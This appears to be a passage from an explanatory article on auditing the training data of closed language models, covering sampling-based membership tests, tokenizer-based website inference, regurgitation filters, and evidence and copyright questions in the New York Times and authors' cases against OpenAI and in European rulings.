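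The partial credit in step 3 matters because ten samples will often miss the true word. Suppose the true word is "dawn", and two of the ten samples are "sunrise", with a similarity of 0.8, but none is "dawn". Each "sunrise" counts as 0.135, so the estimated probability is about 0.027 and its logarithm is −3.6. Counting only exact matches would give zero, which the method replaces with 10⁻⁸, whose logarithm is −18.4. In a 32-word text, that would make the mean log-probability almost half a nat lower than it is with partial credit.

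The researchers tested three models from 2025 on 32-word passages from WikiMIA-25, an updated version of WikiMIA.

| Model | AUC | Members caught at 5% false positives | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% | $266.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% | $78.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.663 | 22.1% | $240.70 |

Each test took about 240,000 requests, or roughly a thousand per passage. The cost was about a dollar per passage for GPT-5-Chat and Claude. Longer texts need more requests, so a 1,000-word article would take 30,000 requests and cost at least $33 with GPT-5-Chat.

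The accuracy figures probably depend heavily on the age of the texts. Nobody outside these companies knows exactly what the models trained on, so the benchmark's labels have to rely on dates. As with ReCaLL, the prefixes may also help to separate texts by age. In one of the researchers' own checks, on the original WikiMIA with Pythia 6.9B, the method had an AUC of 0.848 with Wikipedia prefixes but only 0.565 with GitHub prefixes, although both sets had correct membership labels. Without prefixes, the AUC was 0.588. Resemblance between the prefixes and the passage therefore seems to matter a great deal, which adds to the doubt about the accuracy figures. The researchers also used MIMIR, but in the low-overlap version, which makes membership tests look better than they are.

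Ten samples per word are also too few to measure a weak trace of training in a short passage. If every word had a probability of 30%, sampling error alone would be about 0.085 nats per word for a 32-word passage. That is nearly three times the effect of one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment. More samples or longer texts reduce the error, but halving it takes four times as many requests.

### What a published tokenizer reveals

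Some companies that keep their model weights secret still publish a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A string that is rare in ordinary text therefore becomes a token only if it is frequent enough in the text used to build the tokenizer.

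Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, use a tokenizer's vocabulary to test whether the text it was built from included a particular website. Suppose that a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token, and that a product name occurs 950 times elsewhere and 80 times on one site. The name becomes a token only if the developer included the site. A word like "because" becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary is not evidence that the site was included.

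In practice, an auditor doesn't know how often each string occurs elsewhere. The method estimates this with "shadow" tokenizers:

1. Train 8 to 20 tokenizers, each on a random half of a pool of websites.
2. Count how many of their vocabularies contain each token. A token that few of them contain is rare.
3. Split the suspect site's text with the published tokenizer and measure what share of the resulting tokens are rare.
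4. Subtract the average share under the shadow tokenizers that learned without the site.

The full method adds two other measures of rarity. On 4,133 websites from C4, half of them members, its AUC was 0.750 with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 0.875 with one of 200,000. With the larger vocabulary, it identified 36.8% of member sites at a 1% false-positive rate. A flag at that threshold multiplies the odds of membership by about 37, compared with 3.8 for a single document under the reference ratio in the OLMo 2 experiment. A whole website gives the test far more text than a single document does. Members were also chosen at random, so a difference in age between members and non-members can't explain the result.

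A commercial tokenizer would be harder to test. Jain and colleagues trained all the tokenizers themselves, so their shadow tokenizers used the same pool of sites and the same training procedure as the target. An outside auditor would have to guess at both. The developer may also have trained the tokenizer and the model on different data, in which case a positive result would be evidence only about the tokenizer's training data.

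Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that used the order of a tokenizer's merges to estimate the proportions of different kinds of data in its training text, but in their own analysis the order added little evidence about particular sites.

### Why silence does not show absence

An auditor might instead ask an assistant for a passage and see whether it appears. If it doesn't, the reason may be that the developer has stopped the model from reproducing it. In a September 2026 brief in a case brought by book authors, OpenAI (2026) describes four measures against regurgitation:

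- The company removes repeated passages from the training data, including near-copies.
- It adjusts training to discourage memorisation, for example by not repeating any excerpt until the model has been through the whole training set.
- It trains the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text.
- It checks the output against a list of training sequences as the model generates it.

Only the first two are meant to reduce how much the model memorises. The refusals and the output check can hide a passage that the model could still produce.

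The output check uses a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether a sequence is on a list without storing the list. The test never misses a sequence on the list, though it occasionally flags one that isn't. OpenAI could not include its whole training set, so it ran internal tests to find the sequences the model was most likely to regurgitate and listed those. An auditor who sees only the filtered output may therefore fail to extract the passages the model has memorised best.

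Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining regurgitation* that researchers have recovered long passages of books from production models. Other experiments have found that fine-tuning can restore recall that post-training had suppressed. A service's failure to reproduce a text in normal use is therefore weak evidence that the text is absent from the model's weights, and even weaker evidence that the developer did not train on it.

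### Two rates in the case against OpenAI

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. A federal court in New York is now handling the case together with similar suits by book authors and other news publishers. On September 4, 2026, the news publishers and both companies asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) describes the filings as a critical new phase of the dispute. The court had not ruled as of November 2, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

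In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million logged ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 word-for-word reproductions, a rate of 0.00012%. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011% in their own searches of conversations.

This rate is the product of two quantities:

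rate in conversations = share of conversations that call for the text × chance that the service then reproduces it

The rate at which passages from old news articles appear in ChatGPT's conversation logs depends on how often users ask for them as well as on how much the model has memorised. If one user in a million asks for a passage and the model always supplies it, the rate is 0.0001%. The rate is the same if one user in a thousand asks and the model supplies the passage once in a thousand times, even though the model has memorised the articles thoroughly in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

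The publishers' experts also tested for the second quantity. According to OpenAI, experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, some of them on non-public models or in configurations that ordinary ChatGPT users can't select. OpenAI says they obtained parts of less than 2.6% of the publishers' articles and, from each of the articles in that share, under 4.4% of the text on average. OpenAI presents these figures as small, but the *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, according to the trade publication PPC Land, so a share close to 2.6% would be more than 150,000 articles.

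Targeted testing can also miss memorised text. The case covers about 10.8 million works across all five publishers, so 250 million prompts, spread evenly, would give about 23 per work. A passage with a generation probability of 1% has a 21% chance of appearing at least once in 23 independent attempts.

OpenAI's expert ran two tests. In one test, he found no reproductions in 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 randomly chosen works. In the other, he used 9,400 prompts designed to induce copying from 19 works and recovered 2.3% of the text on average. The difference shows how much the result depends on the prompt.

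The rate in conversations is better evidence of whether readers use ChatGPT as a substitute for the original articles, while targeted tests are better evidence of what the model has memorised. Substitution matters for fair use, the American defence that permits some unlicensed copying. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side, Sag (2026) argues that courts should use outputs under realistic conditions to judge whether a use is transformative, another part of the fair-use test. On that view, text that only an expert can extract should count for little.

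### Problems with counting in the logs

Some matches in the logs may come from articles that users pasted in or that ChatGPT's browsing feature fetched. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing browsing with pretraining, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The matches are also short. The two longest that OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words, while extraction researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

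In a July 2026 motion, The New York Times (2026) and its co-plaintiffs ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. They allege that OpenAI denied for two years that it could search its training data and logs, although it had already done so, and that it kept deleting logs after a court ordered it to preserve them. If OpenAI deleted conversations that differed from the rest, a sample of the remaining ones cannot give the true rate. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

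Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it introduced its filter. The book authors later searched 108 million conversations, the combined size of the two sets, and found 31 reproductions of their books. OpenAI's expert had found 14 in the first set of 20 million. If the larger sample included the pre-filter logs, the filter is probably not the main reason that reproduction is rare in ordinary use. But the two sides may have counted reproductions differently.

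In targeted tests, the authors' expert obtained a run of 1,899 consecutive words from *A Game of Thrones* after more than 5.3 million prompts, most of them passages from the books with an instruction to continue. OpenAI stresses that this is only 0.62% of the novel, but the length of the run is far stronger evidence of memorisation than its share of the book. The run is about 2,600 tokens long, and even a one-in-5.3-million chance of getting them all right requires an average probability of about 99.4% per token.

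### How the publishers try to prove training

The court gave the publishers access to OpenAI's training data, so they do not have to infer from outputs that OpenAI trained on their articles. Their experts had to search the data in a tightly controlled environment that OpenAI set up in San Francisco. According to OpenAI, the experts contend that it used 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

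A search still needs a rule for what counts as a match. PPC Land reports that the *Times* and the Daily News group seek summary judgment only on articles that pass two tests. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy that the defendants held, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. Articles below those thresholds would go to a jury. Because the rule allows for small edits, it can also match a syndicated version of a story, though this may not matter to a publisher that owns the story.

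The authors can show training exposure even more simply, because OpenAI admits that it used books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For the purposes of its motion, it does not dispute that it used one or more of the authors' books in pretraining. In both groups of cases, then, memorisation matters less as evidence of training than as evidence of what the model can output and what its weights contain.

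### Are memorised texts copies?

Copyright owners usually have a stronger claim if the model itself is a copy of their work, because the developer may then infringe by keeping or distributing it, whatever users do with it. Early American suits argued that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because it was trained on protected works. According to Lemley and Cooper, courts generally rejected this argument, and no American court has yet decided whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it.

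Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model contained copies of its training data. In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, and found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which had also appeared in its outputs. The court reasoned, much as extraction researchers do, that lyrics of that length and complexity could not have appeared by chance. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal.

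Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in the outputs. They consider this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley has represented the defendants in several of these cases, including suits against Meta and Anthropic, though according to the article he had no clients as of July 2026.

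Cooper's earlier article with Grimmelmann supports a broader test, under which a text is in the model if someone could reconstruct it by any means.

The choice of test could change the outcome for a book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*, but a user could realistically extract only about an eighth of it by random sampling, and would have to supply the text that precedes each passage. A court might not consider that straightforward, but under the broader test, all the memorised text could count as a copy. The two tests give the same result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which the same model can reproduce almost in full from a few words.

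The functional test is also harder to apply to a closed service. A court would have to decide whether extraction must be straightforward for an ordinary ChatGPT user or for someone with direct access to the model. If ordinary use is the standard, a model could stop counting as containing a copy once a filter is added, even though its weights haven't changed.

OpenAI denies that its models store any particular excerpt during pretraining. It accepts that a model may memorise a passage that recurs hundreds of times in the training data, but calls this highly atypical. The controlled experiments support its account of the cause, since repetition increases extractability more than any other factor, but they don't support the inference that the text isn't in the weights. A model that can continue a novel for 1,899 words must hold that wording in some form, even if no part of the model file contains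 it as readable text.

### Checking the EU's training-data summaries

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, which would disclose some of what auditors try to infer. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources in more general terms. For scraped text, they have to list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer. Developers don't have to list individual works.

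An outside test could rarely prove such a summary false. Suppose an auditor finds strong evidence that a model trained on articles from a news site that the summary omits. The site may be among the 90% of domains that the developer doesn't have to list, or the model may have learned the articles from copies on other sites. The auditor would have to show how much text the developer took from the site, which a membership test doesn't measure.

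A large public dataset missing from the summary would be easier to detect, because an auditor could combine weak evidence from thousands of its documents. But the most sensitive tests for whole collections require token probabilities and a well-matched control set. The tokenizer method requires neither and already works on whole websites, so it is a promising way to choose which domains to ask the developer about. Confirming the developer's answer would still require searching the training data.
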